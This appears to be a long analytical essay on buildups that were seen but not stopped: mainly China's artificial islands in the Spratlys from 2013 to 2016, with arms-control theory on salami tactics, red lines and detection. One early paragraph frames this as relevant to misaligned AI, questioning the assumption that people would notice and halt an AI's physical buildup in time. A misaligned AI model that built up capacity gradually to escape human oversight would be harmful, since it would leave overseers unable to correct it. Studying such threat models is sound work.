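# Buildups watched in real time and not stopped: China's artificial islands, North Korea's nuclear weapons and the growth of AI

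## Seeing a buildup and acting on it

Between 2013 and 2016 China turned several coral reefs in the South China Sea into islands with runways, harbours and radar. The reefs are in the Spratlys, a group of reefs and islets that several governments claim. Dredgers brought up sand and coral and piled it on the reefs until there was dry land, a process called land reclamation. Satellites photographed the work while the islands were still piles of sand. Images from March 2015, published by The Guardian (2015), show a dredging vessel spraying sand onto the coral. At Fiery Cross Reef reclamation began in August 2014 and the main landmass was complete by November, according to a tracker reproduced in *Island Building*, a page from the Philippine maritime institute IMOA. Grading for a runway was visible by February 2015, and three civilian test flights had landed there by January 2016, according to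 *Airstrips Near Completion* from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a Washington research project that publishes satellite images of the region.

In early 2016 James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, wrote to Senator John McCain that China would finish its Spratly facilities in late 2016 or early 2017. AMTI (2017) checked the forecast against its own images and found it nearly right. The naval, air, radar and defensive works at the three largest bases were largely complete, and China could send combat aircraft and mobile missile launchers there at any time. Other governments had protested during the construction, but none stopped it.

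Such episodes are relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. People who worry about this risk are often told that such a system would first have to build its own factories, robots or weapons, and that people would see this in time to stop it.

### Buildups, slices and red lines

A buildup is the gradual creation of new military or industrial capacity, as when a navy builds destroyers in its own yards. Capturing a neighbour's fleet is a seizure of existing capacity. Buildups take months or years and can be photographed as they happen, so they ought to be easier to interrupt than seizures.

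A fait accompli is a change made before the other side can prevent it, which leaves that side to accept it or escalate. For example, someone who comes back from holiday to find the neighbour's new fence a foot inside their garden can either live with it or start a quarrel. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, stresses that once the change is physical and only force could undo it, the defender becomes responsible for any war that follows. The same article cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become less common since 1945, but states have continued to seize small areas and then try to avoid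 war.

Salami tactics are a way of taking a large gain in steps, each too small to be worth a fight. The phrase goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting rival parties away like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that children had invented the method. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight.

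An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a rival wants ten slices, each worth 1 to the defender, and that by fighting the defender would lose 5 but save the disputed slice and end the campaign. If the defender considers only the disputed slice each time, it gives way ten times and loses 10 to avoid losing 5. Fighting over the first slice would save an expected 1 + 9*q*, where *q* is the probability the defender gives to the rival taking the other nine. That is more than 5 once *q* passes 4/9, or about 44%. *Salami Tactics* makes the same comparison in a formal model, where the defender should accept a fait accompli when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it can expect to save.

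In this example, the defender has almost no evidence at the first slice about the other nine. By the seventh the pattern is obvious, but only four slices are left to save. If the lost slices can't be recovered, a fight that costs 5 is no longer worthwhile, even for a defender who is certain the rest will be taken. An expansionist state can also influence *q* directly. *Salami Tactics* lists some ways to do this, such as describing its ambitions as limited, appealing to accepted principles, or blaming the latest step on private citizens.

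A red line is a declared limit with a stated response for whoever crosses it. The United States and France drew one against the use of chemical weapons in Syria, and the Syrian army crossed it in August 2013 with a massive sarin attack on Ghouta (Tertrais 2018, *Syria*). President Obama did not follow through, a failure that Erdem, in *The Trouble with Red Lines*, connects with the later difficulty of setting limits for Russia in Ukraine. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest in which one state attempts faits accomplis and the other tries to rule them out. Where a government draws the line matters a good deal in such a contest. Altman and Miller note that a state trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons could forbid enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high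 one for bombs), building a weapon, or testing one. Each choice leaves the other side something to exploit, since a line drawn at testing, for instance, permits everything short of a test.

A response is an action that stops, reverses or seriously slows a buildup. A statement of concern, however strongly worded, is a protest. Schelling gives an example of protest followed by response. In 1945 French forces under de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, meaning to annex it, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Arguments did not persuade them to leave. In June President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew.

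### From detection to action

Before anyone responds to a buildup, someone has to detect it, someone has to understand what it is for, and a person or body with the authority to act has to decide to do so. There also has to be an available action whose downsides the decider will accept.

Detection has become harder in some fields and easier in others. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that in 1961 a few advanced technologies aimed at Soviet test sites could catch a forbidden nuclear test, but four decades later monitors had to follow many kinds of activity in many countries. Large construction in the open is easy to detect, and anyone with a subscription to satellite images could follow the dredgers building China's artificial islands.

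A photograph of a runway does not establish who will use it or for what purpose. The first flights into Fiery Cross were civilian. China was also not the only government building in the Spratlys at the time. AMTI's *Before and After* marked four places with significant construction or reclamation in the previous year, and one of them, Itu Aba, was Taiwan's. Roberts describes the same difficulty with biological weapons, where treaties permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, but the line between them is unclear. Evidence that convinces one government may also fail to convince its allies. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations), but it did not persuade many allies, some of whom concluded that the American evidence was unreliable.

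Once a buildup has been seen, governments still have to decide whether to act. Schelling observes that every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and that the threshold is usually unclear. No government, for example, starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border. Deciding is harder when several governments are involved, because the same buildup threatens them unequally. Roberts found that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, took little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

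Finally, Truman could put pressure on the French with little sacrifice, and they could not easily respond with force. By contrast, removing a finished island would take military action against the people on it, and milder options such as sanctions punish the builder without restoring the reef. *Salami Tactics* lists burdensome retaliation and unlikely reversal among the conditions that make the method attractive.

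If the four steps were independent and each succeeded four times in five, a response would follow in about 41 cases out of 100. Perfect detection would raise that only to about 51. These figures are illustrative, and the steps are certainly not independent. A small, reversible action needs less proof of purpose than an air strike, and a government with no acceptable action has a motive to find the evidence unconvincing. Roberts suspected a similar motive among American partners, for whom arguing about the evidence must be more convenient than agreeing to penalties.

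### "After detection—what?"

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the early and still standard statement of the problem. He first worked it out in a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), which considered the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. The better-known version appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 as "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate concerned how to catch a cheat. Iklé objected that a state planning to cheat also considers what will happen after it is caught, and goes ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

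Roberts summarises Iklé's assessment of the possible reactions to a violation. World opinion does little, partly because it forgets quickly. Economic and political sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and they are hard to keep up because the injured country usually does not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that has already happened. Military measures that merely restore the situation before the agreement are also a weak deterrent. The violator gains if the injured country does not react and is only back where it started if it does, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures that leave the violator worse off than before would deter, and these require the injured country to spend more on its own defence and accept the risk of a sharper arms competition. Iklé doubted that democracies in the Cold War would make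 these sacrifices.

Roberts reread the essay in 2001 and thought that the tools had improved. By then there were inspectorates, review conferences and a Security Council with formal duties under several treaties. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator with North Korea, credited sanctions with helping to influence that government in the 1990s. Most of the political difficulties remained. They are worse when a buildup breaks no agreement, because the government watching it must then persuade others that there is anything to respond to.

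The idea that watching deters has nevertheless come back. In 2021 General David Berger, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, proposed "deterrence by detection", arguing that three aircraft carriers would not stop China's coast guard and maritime militia from scaring off fishing boats. He thought it might work better to convince an adversary that it could do nothing unseen or unpublicised. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, reprints a 2023 reply to this. American exposure did not stop the Soviet Union's radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, or the Russian cruise missile that broke the treaty on intermediate-range forces. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States published a great deal of intelligence about the Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, but Russia still invaded. Trachtenberg grants that the disclosures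 helped to unite the allies afterwards. That benefit belongs to the third of the four steps, the decision to act, rather than to deterrence.

### Why failures alone cannot explain failure

Trachtenberg's examples are all cases in which exposure failed, while advocates of deterrence by detection cite apparent successes. Bilal Saab and the retired general Frank McKenzie, whose article Trachtenberg discusses, note that the United States publicised intelligence in November 2022 about a possible Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and that no attack came. The publicity may have stopped it, or Iran may never have decided to attack. Neither kind of example alone can show how much difference exposure makes.

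The same problem affects any study limited to buildups that were watched and not stopped. China's island building in the Spratlys from 2013 to 2016 and North Korea's nuclear programme from 1992 to its first test in 2006 have several features in common, but those features did not necessarily cause the inaction. Gradualness is the most obvious possible cause, but the Soviet buildup in Cuba was also gradual. Schelling remarks that the Soviet Union proceeded there by degrees, apparently without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much, and in October 1962 it met a naval blockade. Gradualness therefore cannot be the whole explanation for inaction, and we can see this only by including cases where governments acted.

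One precedent for a wider comparison is *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021), which examines Iklé's question through four violations: German rearmament under the Versailles treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. It applies the same questions to each case, including why deterrence failed, what responses the injured states considered, what the violator did to fend them off, and whether one side cared much more about the outcome. Because all four states cheated, the comparison can help explain why some responses worked better than others, but it is much less useful for explaining why most states keep most agreements.

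Including buildups that met resistance does not close this last gap. A government that expects a blockade or an air strike may never start to build, leaving nothing for a satellite to photograph. Recorded buildups, resisted or not, come mostly from governments that thought they had a fair chance of finishing.

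## China's islands in the Spratlys, 2013 to 2016

China had some reason to expect that it could enlarge its reefs in the Spratlys without a fight, because it already occupied them and its neighbours had been enlarging theirs for forty years. China, Taiwan and Vietnam each claim the whole group, while the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim parts of it. The islands have no native population, so governments assert ownership mainly by keeping small garrisons on them.

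Other governments took the best sites before China arrived. Taiwan has had a permanent garrison on Itu Aba, the largest island, since 1956. The Philippines had outposts on five islets by 1978, Malaysia occupied three features in the 1980s, and Vietnam held about 21 by 1988. China arrived that year, fought a short naval battle with Vietnam and took six unoccupied reefs and rocks. It added Mischief Reef in 1994. By one count, Vietnam eventually held 27 features, the Philippines 9, China 7, Malaysia 5 and Taiwan 1. Among the governments with outposts, China held the least dry land and was the only one without an airstrip.

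Earlier building was on a small scale. The US Department of Defense (2015), in *The Asia-Pacific Maritime Security Strategy*, reports that the Philippines added about 14 acres for a runway at Thitu Island and Malaysia added 70. Taiwan had added about 8 acres at Itu Aba since August 2013. Vietnam was the most active builder between 2009 and 2014, when it added about 60 acres at seven outposts. It kept building while protesting against China's work, and AMTI's *Vietnam's Island Building* later put its total at just over 120 acres at ten features, most of it less than two years old. In 2002, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed a non-binding declaration that called for restraint and for leaving empty features unoccupied. It did not mention enlarging reefs that a government already held.

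Chinese engineers had been drawing up plans for several years. In 2012 a state shipbuilder put computer images of an artificial island on its website, with a runway, a small port and greenhouses, then took them down as "too sensitive". Chinese maritime experts later said the government had held back to avoid too much controversy. By the end of 2013 China had a new kind of ship and more reason to go ahead. It had quarrelled with Manila over Scarborough Shoal. Manila had taken the wider dispute to international arbitration and was negotiating to let American forces use Philippine bases, and Vietnam and others were improving their outposts.

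### Making an island out of a reef

The ship was the *Tianjing*, or "Sky Whale", a 127-metre cutter-suction dredger that a state company had operated since about 2010. Its rotating cutter head could reach 30 metres down to break up coral and compacted sand on the seabed. Pumps on such a dredger suck up the debris with sea water and push the mixture through a floating pipeline onto the reef, or into barges alongside. The water drains off, leaving sand and gravel. Other vessels shape the heap, and crews build sea walls to hold it.

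The dredger *Tianjing* could move 4,500 cubic metres of material an hour, and because it had its own engines it could sail from reef to reef without a tug. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea* (2015), a briefing for the US Congress, reports a Chinese commentator's estimate that the ship pumped more than 10 million cubic metres of sand and sea water in 193 days up to June 2014. By then there were about 142 acres of new land. Over that area, 10 million cubic metres would form a layer 17 metres thick, so most of it must have been water that drained away or sand that the sea took back. The ship still made 27 acres of land and a harbour at Johnson South Reef in less than three months, while a Chinese warship stood guard outside. Later sites had many more dredgers, with at least six at Fiery Cross by November 2014 and at least two dozen at Mischief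 Reef in 2015.

### From the first dredger to the finished bases

The table shows the construction alongside what outsiders saw and did. The acreages are final totals for each reef and add up to 3,229. *Getting Serious About Strategy in the South China Sea* (Brands and Cooper, 2018) gives a similar total of roughly 3,200 acres (13 square kilometres).

| What China built | When outsiders saw it, and who they were | What they did |
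|---|---|---|
| September 2013: the *Tianjing* arrives at Cuarteron Reef and leaves without dredging | Ship-tracking records show it; analysts pieced its route together by June 2014 | Nothing in public |
| December 2013 to March 2014: 27 acres at Johnson South | A commercial satellite, 22 January; a Philippine aircraft, 25 February; possibly Manila as early as December | Manila sent Beijing a diplomatic protest on 4 April |
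| March to June 2014: 61 acres at Cuarteron, 18 at Hughes, 36 at Gaven | Satellites from March; the Philippine military and the defence press by June | Manila published its Johnson South photographs on 15 May; the US defence secretary criticised the work on 31 May |
| June to early August 2014: construction on the first four reefs | Satellites | The Philippines and the United States proposed a freeze on building; ASEAN did not take it up |
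| From August 2014: 665 acres at Fiery Cross | A satellite, 8 August; newspapers worldwide in November | Washington asked China to stop on 22 November |
| From January 2015: 1,408 acres at Mischief, 1,014 at Subi | Satellites, 25 January; Manila announced the work from February | Philippine protest in February; first critical ASEAN statement in April; US surveillance flight with a CNN crew in May |
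| June to October 2015: China announces the end of dredging at some reefs and continues at Mischief and Subi | AMTI, from images taken in June and September | Criticism from the G7; an American call for all claimants to halt |
| September 2015: Xi Jinping says in Washington that China does not intend to militarise the islands; runways are under way at Subi and Mischief | AMTI, from images released that month | A US destroyer passes Subi on 27 October |
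| January to May 2016: first landings at Fiery Cross; radar at Cuarteron | Satellites and Chinese state media | A second US destroyer passes a Spratly island, Fiery Cross, in May |
| July 2016: construction continues at all seven reefs | Satellites | An arbitral tribunal rules against most of China's claims; China rejects the ruling |
| 2017: hangars, missile shelters and radar nearly complete at the three largest bases | AMTI, in March and June | More patrols, but no attempt to remove the bases |

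Accounts give different starting dates, mainly because the dredger arrived in September 2013 but did not pile up sand until December.

### How early the warning came

Governments and specialists knew about the islands in 2014, a year before many other people did. Satellite pictures of the dredging spread through the press in 2015, when Admiral Harry Harris, the American naval commander in the Pacific, spoke of a "great wall of sand". In May 2014 Manila had released photographs, including two taken that February and March. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's (Is)land Reclamation in the South China Sea* (2014) set them beside pictures of the same reef from 2012 and 2013. The 2012 picture showed only empty sea, according to Santos (2014), *Chinese reclamation on Mabini Reef likely for military purposes*. In June 2014 the defence publisher Jane's used the position signals that ships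 broadcast to confirm the Philippine reports, in *China goes all out with major island building project in Spratlys*.

The phrase "in real time" overstates how closely the work at the first reefs was watched. The dredger *Tianjing* began at Johnson South on 17 December 2013 and finished there by 3 March 2014. It finished at Hughes Reef on 3 April. Manila protested the next day but did not mention Hughes. Philippine crews had spotted dredgers in March while searching for the missing airliner MH370, and the public learned of the work in the middle of May.

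Across the campaign as a whole, however, most of the land was built after 2014. On 4 April 2014 there were 27 acres at Johnson South, 18 at Hughes and perhaps 5 at Cuarteron, if the dredger had worked there at an even pace. Together that was about 50 acres, or 1.6% of the final total. Counting all of Cuarteron would raise the share to only 3.3%. When ASEAN's ministers met in August 2014 and did not adopt the proposed freeze, 142 acres existed, or 4.4%. Fiery Cross brought the share to about 25% by the end of the year. The other three-quarters came from Mischief and Subi, where dredging began in January 2015. Someone who started paying attention only in the first weeks of 2015 would therefore still have had warning of most of the land before it existed.

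Early observers had trouble judging the scale of the work but forecast its general course well. Manila put Johnson South at 74 acres, nearly three times its real size, and suggested that China would build an airstrip there, which it never did. In June 2014 Chinese experts told the press that Beijing planned a large island with an airstrip and port at Fiery Cross, and Philippine officials concluded that the next site would be Fiery Cross or Subi. On 4 August a Chinese official dismissed the reports of an airfield and described the work as small and necessary construction to improve living conditions. Four days later a satellite photographed a dredger at Fiery Cross. Official counts of the new land also lagged behind the dredging. American officials were still quoting 2,000 acres at the end of May 2015, and the Department of Defense then reported more than 2,900 for June. New dredging accounted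 for some of that increase, but probably not all.

The purpose of the work was also fairly clear. Taiwan disclosed in October 2014 that the head of China's navy had toured the sites. At a conference in Beijing that November, a Chinese air force colonel said China needed a base in the South China Sea for its radar system and intelligence gathering, according to the Congressional Research Service. But outsiders could not know how many aircraft and missiles China would eventually station there, and the Pentagon still described that as unclear in July 2015.

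### China's account

When Manila published its photographs, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, did not deny the construction but said that anything China built on the reef was within its sovereignty (reproduced in Erickson 2014). China gave a fuller explanation only in 2015. In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China was building "in our own yard" and would not accept criticism from countries that built illegally in someone else's house. In April Hua said the islands would offer search and rescue, shelter from typhoons, weather observation and fisheries services to ships of all countries, and would also meet military defence needs.

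Chinese commentators described their country as a latecomer. They said it had kept to the 2002 declaration while Vietnam occupied 29 features, four other governments built airfields and neighbours drilled more than a thousand oil wells, and that the United States had said nothing about any of this. Admiral Sun Jianguo told an international security conference in 2015 that China had shown "enormous restraint" and that the scale of the work suited the responsibilities of a major country.

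Much of China's defence was true. Its rivals had built first, and none of them had asked permission. A state may enlarge a feature that it owns, and nobody had settled who owned these. China also built only on reefs that it already occupied, so no other garrison lost its post. But the argument from precedent is weak on scale, because by the Pentagon's count China had made 17 times as much land in 20 months as all the other claimants combined had in 40 years.

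China had no right to build an island at Mischief Reef under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it has joined. Mischief accounts for about 44% of the land China made in the Spratlys. The convention gives a natural island that can support human life or an economy rights over the sea's resources for up to 200 nautical miles. A rock that stays above water at high tide but can support neither has only a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles. A reef that the tide covers usually has no zone of its own, and no country can own it as territory. Building on any of these does not raise its status. In January 2013 the Philippines asked an arbitral tribunal to apply these rules to the Spratlys. The tribunal ruled in July 2016 that three of China's seven reefs, Mischief, Subi and Hughes, were naturally under water at high tide and that the other four were rocks. It also found no legal basis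 for most of China's wider claim, drawn on maps as a line of nine dashes around up to 90% of the South China Sea. Mischief lies inside the Philippines' 200-nautical-mile zone, where only the Philippines may build or authorise artificial islands.

China had refused to take part in the case and rejected the award. The tribunal had no means of enforcing it, and the proceedings took three and a half years, while China dredged all seven reefs in under two. The Philippines also complained that the dredging was altering the features whose natural state the tribunal had to determine.

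### Why the neighbours did not go further

Manila decided early not to confront China at sea. Some of the Philippine navy's ships dated from the Second World War. President Aquino's office said in June 2014 that the Philippines would not answer provocation with military action, and in 2015 his foreign minister confirmed that the country had no plan to interfere with the dredging. Manila went to the tribunal and to ASEAN instead, though Aquino admitted that the 2002 declaration was "not binding, not enforceable".

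A freeze on construction was the most serious attempt to halt the work by agreement. Manila proposed it in June 2014, and in July an American official, Michael Fuchs, set out a version in which claimants would stop any construction that changed the nature, size or capabilities of an outpost but could continue routine maintenance. This was a poor bargain for Beijing because it would have held China to a few small islands with no runway, while Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam kept the airstrips they already had. The freeze would also have bound Vietnam, which would not accept a halt that applied to itself. Wang Yi said that China could endorse a freeze and talks on a code of conduct if Manila dropped its arbitration case. Manila would then have given up its only legal means of pressure in return for a voluntary promise.

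ASEAN works by consensus, and its ten members had differing interests in the dispute. Most claim nothing in the Spratlys, and Myanmar, which chaired the group in 2014, was close to Beijing. The association's secretary-general said that the August meeting did not discuss the American proposal. In April 2015 ASEAN's leaders issued their first critical statement, which recorded the serious concerns of "some leaders" about land reclamation but did not name China or ask for a halt. A summit with President Obama in February 2016 produced a joint statement, but The Washington Times (2016) found little sign that the leaders were ready to adopt specific measures against Beijing.

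### The argument in Washington

The United States had the only navy that could have stopped the dredgers, but its policy of taking no position on who owns the Spratlys gave it a principled reason for caution. Ashton Carter, who became defence secretary in 2015, told ASEAN's defence ministers that Washington did not take sides in the dispute but did take "the side of peaceful resolution", in remarks published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. This neutrality let Washington work with several rival claimants at once. It also meant that American officials could not dispute China's ownership of the reefs, so they objected to the speed and size of the work and called on everyone to stop. Brands and Cooper raise the sceptic's question of why the United States should run risks to keep Beijing off reefs that, on Washington's own view, might be Chinese.

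It could also reasonably be argued that the bases would matter little in a war. They stand on sand behind sea walls, their important facilities are packed into a small space, and their supplies come hundreds of miles by sea. The Congressional Research Service judged them vulnerable, especially to American forces, but added that attacking them would take time and aircraft away from other tasks in the opening days of a war, and that a Southeast Asian country would find them much harder to destroy. The bases were mainly useful in peacetime, when Chinese fishing boats, coastguard cutters and patrol aircraft could refuel there and stay longer in waters that other countries claimed. Officials concerned chiefly with a war against China could therefore regard the islands as a nuisance, though Philippine fishermen had more reason to worry about them.

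By the spring of 2015 the administration was openly divided. In a report from Singapore, Browne, Lubold and Moss described a debate in Washington between those who wanted to challenge China's behaviour and those who feared a military confrontation or a new Cold War. In March, leading senators of both parties had written to ask for specific actions to slow the work. In May the press learned that the Pentagon was planning to send ships and aircraft within 12 nautical miles of the new islands, but the White House did not approve a patrol until October.

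The diplomatic calendar explains part of the delay. Xi was due in Washington on a state visit in September, and an April 2016 editorial circulated by Sightline Media Group accused the administration of holding back the first patrol until he had gone home. Obama also wanted Chinese help on other matters, including climate change. The two governments had announced a climate agreement in November 2014, while dredgers were filling in Fiery Cross, and the Paris climate conference opened a month after the first patrol. Climate policy may have held back the navy, but this is an inference from the timing and from what Obama stood to lose. Brands and Cooper write that Beijing would probably have withdrawn cooperation on climate change and North Korea if Washington had tried to force it off the islands.

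In April 2016 Navy Times' *4-star admiral wants to confront China* reported that Harris, by then in charge of all US forces in the Pacific, was pressing for military operations within 12 miles of the islands and meeting White House resistance at nearly every turn. Its sources, two unnamed defence officials, also described a "gag order" from the national security adviser, Susan Rice, telling commanders to avoid public comment on the South China Sea before Obama met Xi at a nuclear summit. The administration denied this, according to International Business Times' *South China Sea Controversy*, and Harris said in a statement that any claim of a disconnect between him and the White House was "simply not true". He may well have been protecting the privacy of his advice, which he mentioned in the same statement. Whether or not the gag order existed, the White House had ordered defence officials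 six months earlier to say nothing publicly about the first patrol, according to The New York Times' *White House Moves to Reassure Allies With South China Sea Patrol* (2015). On the day of the patrol, Carter avoided the question for part of a Senate hearing before confirming that the ship had sailed.

### What the patrols could do

The US Navy has run freedom-of-navigation patrols since 1979. On these patrols, a warship openly sails through water where a government claims more control than international law allows, so that the claim does not gain acceptance through silence. On 27 October 2015 the destroyer USS *Lassen* passed within 12 nautical miles of Subi Reef, the first time since 2012 that the navy had sent a ship that close to a Chinese-held reef in the Spratlys.

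Carter explained in a letter two months later that the *Lassen* had challenged only China's demand for advance notice or permission. Commentators had assumed that the ship was denying China any territorial sea at Subi, because the reef is naturally under water at high tide. But Subi lies within 12 miles of Sandy Cay, a natural feature that probably has its own territorial sea, and the law lets the cay's owner measure that sea from the reef. The *Lassen* had switched off its fire-control radar and flown no helicopters, as required for innocent passage, the quick, peaceful transit that any ship may make through a foreign territorial sea. On the same voyage it also passed features held by Vietnam and the Philippines without notifying either country. An official said the administration wanted to assert its rights, but "not to the point where we were poking the Chinese in the eye".

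Two Chinese warships followed the *Lassen* and told it to leave, but did nothing more. China responded similarly when the USS *William P. Lawrence* passed Fiery Cross in May 2016. The patrols showed that the new islands had not closed the water around them to the US Navy. Japan, Australia, Malaysia and the Philippines welcomed the *Lassen*'s patrol, which was the first.

The freedom-of-navigation patrols could not have had much effect on the construction, because they contested claims to water rather than land, and nearly all the dredging was over before the first one sailed. China also cited the patrols as a reason to build. After the *Lassen* passed, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China might have to speed up its building if others kept stirring up trouble, and after the patrol at Fiery Cross it said that such patrols justified the defence facilities. In the terms set out earlier,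 the patrols were a form of protest. The real military operations that Harris proposed near the islands would have been a stronger and riskier protest, but they would not have physically changed the islands either.

### Xi's pledge

At the White House on 25 September 2015 Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratlys. According to Pacific Forum's *South China Sea aftermath*, Carter answered in November that China's conduct would have to match those words. Xi had stated only an intention, and he did not define militarisation. Within weeks a Chinese spokesperson said that a limited number of defensive military facilities was consistent with the statement. The Diplomat's *What US Intelligence Thinks About China's Militarization of the South China Sea* (2016) reported that James Clapper, in a February 2016 letter to Senator McCain, also thought Beijing might see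 "defensive" equipment like that of other claimants as compatible with not militarising the dispute.

By the spring of 2017 each of the three largest bases had hangars for 24 combat aircraft, several larger hangars, and eight hardened shelters with retractable roofs, which AMTI took to be for missile launchers. These facilities were hard to reconcile with China's pledge not to militarise the islands. The pledge had still been useful to Beijing, because it gave American officials something to hold China to when they might have been discussing what to do about the runways.

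### Could a firmer line have worked?

Brands and Cooper criticise the Obama administration for repeatedly warning China against reclamation, construction and militarisation, which raised expectations in Southeast Asia that it was unwilling to meet. They write that by the end of Obama's term, many in the region and some senior American officials thought the administration had drawn red lines and not upheld them. Mira Rapp-Hooper, a specialist in Asian security, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the administration had improved its diplomatic and military position in Southeast Asia but had not responded to the island building as decisively or consistently as it might have. The Strategist's *South China Sea*, an Australian commentary, was harsher and argued that Beijing was counting on "ASEAN incapacity, allied timidity and US inaction".

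The warnings came without a stated response, so strictly speaking they were not red lines. Baldor (2015) noted in *China, U.S. at impasse over Chinese land reclamation projects* that when Carter demanded a halt in Singapore in May 2015, he and other officials gave no details of how the United States would obtain one. Washington had been more definite in January 2014, when a White House official said that the United States would change its military presence in the region if China declared an air defence identification zone over the South China Sea (an area in which it would require aircraft to identify themselves). China had not declared one by the time Brands and Cooper wrote. This is weak evidence that explicit threats work, because it is a single case and China would have had difficulty enforcing a zone before the Spratly runways and radars were ready.

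Officials defended their record by pointing to a longer contest. At the Naval War College in May 2016, Carter likened the rivalry to the fifty-year standoff with the Soviet Union and predicted a "long campaign of firmness, and gentle but strong pushback", which would end when China changed from within, according to Government Executive's *Carter* (2016). In the meantime the United States was gaining access to more bases, training its partners and spending $425 million over five years to help them watch and police their own waters. The Philippines in particular became easier for American forces to use, but these measures did not address Carter's earlier call in Singapore for an immediate and lasting halt.

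The critics' case depends on the United States having had some usable form of pressure while the dredgers were still at work. The Congressional Research Service saw no way for the United States to directly stop the work short of military intervention, and said that the remaining options were ways of penalizing China for continuing. It listed tougher statements, more publicity, more naval operations, aid to neighbours and arms sales to Taiwan. Most of these would have hurt China somewhat, but none would have interrupted the dredging. For the future, Brands and Cooper proposed a more direct penalty, explicitly threatening sanctions against the people and companies that carry out reclamation. Washington could have made that threat in January 2015, when its allies had already seen Fiery Cross become an island but three-quarters of the eventual land did not yet exist. There is no way to know whether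 the state companies involved would have cared.

Nobody in the region seems to have considered force seriously, and by the time critics wrote their histories the chance to use it at low risk had gone. Brands and Cooper examine "rollback", meaning a blockade of the islands or an attack on them. They think it would work but reject it because China's leaders would probably fight rather than accept such a humiliation, and because most of the region would blame the United States. They prefer to accept the existing islands, draw a firm line against new ones and penalize China for further gains.

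Analysts disagree more deeply about how China would have reacted to resistance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The False Choice of War or Accommodation in the South China Sea* argues that China is averse to risk and has backed down almost every time the United States stood firm. The Australian strategist Hugh White thought Beijing would not back down, leaving Washington to choose between humiliation and a grave risk of major war. The Lowy Institute's *Making sense of the known unknowns in the South China Sea* describes White's view and disputes it.

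The dredging offers some support to both. China had shelved its plans for years to avoid controversy, and it changed its public explanations when criticism grew, so it did care about the reaction. It also stopped making land when, as Clapper told McCain, Fiery Cross, Mischief and Subi still had enough reef for more than 1,000 additional acres. Perhaps the protests and the prospect of patrols helped to end the dredging, or perhaps China simply had the three airfields it wanted. But no protest persuaded it to abandon a reef once it had begun work there. Nobody put ships in the way of the dredgers, the way Vietnam did in 2014 when a Chinese oil rig arrived in waters Vietnam claimed.

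## Three later tests in the same sea: the 2014 oil rig, Scarborough Shoal and Antelope Reef

Several explanations fit the Spratly case about equally well. Perhaps the neighbours were too weak to interfere, Washington was too cautious, China would have pushed through any resistance, or an island is very hard to stop once it is half built. Other episodes in the South China Sea help to distinguish between them. In 2014 Vietnam, though much weaker than China, put ships in its way. In 2016 Washington gave a warning about Scarborough Shoal before any dredger reached it. Since 2021 China has watched Vietnam build islands on reefs that China claims.

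### The oil rig

On 1 May 2014, while Chinese dredgers were working in the Spratlys, Vietnamese authorities noticed a Chinese drilling rig moving south with three service ships through the Paracels. These islands lie north of the Spratlys. China has held all of them since 1974, and Vietnam still claims them. The rig, *Haiyang Shiyou 981*, was worth $1 billion, and the chairman of the state oil company behind it had called such rigs "mobile national territory". By the next afternoon it had stopped 17 nautical miles from Triton Island, and China announced that it would drill until 15 August.

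Green, Hicks and colleagues reconstruct the following ten weeks in *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (2017), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which runs AMTI. The site lay 120 nautical miles from Vietnam's Ly Son Island and 180 from China's Hainan Island. Who had the right to drill there depended on how much weight a court would give the tiny Paracels, so China's legal case was much better than at Mischief Reef.

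Vietnam sent coastguard and fisheries ships at once. A navy official later said the aim was to keep the rig from "establishing a fixed position". China answered with far more ships, about 40 within a day and more than 130 by mid-May, according to Hanoi. It arranged them in rings, with fishing boats on the outside, coastguard cutters in the middle and warships beside the rig. Vietnam had up to 29 ships in the area by 7 May. Many were about 450 tons and faced Chinese cutters of 2,000 tons.

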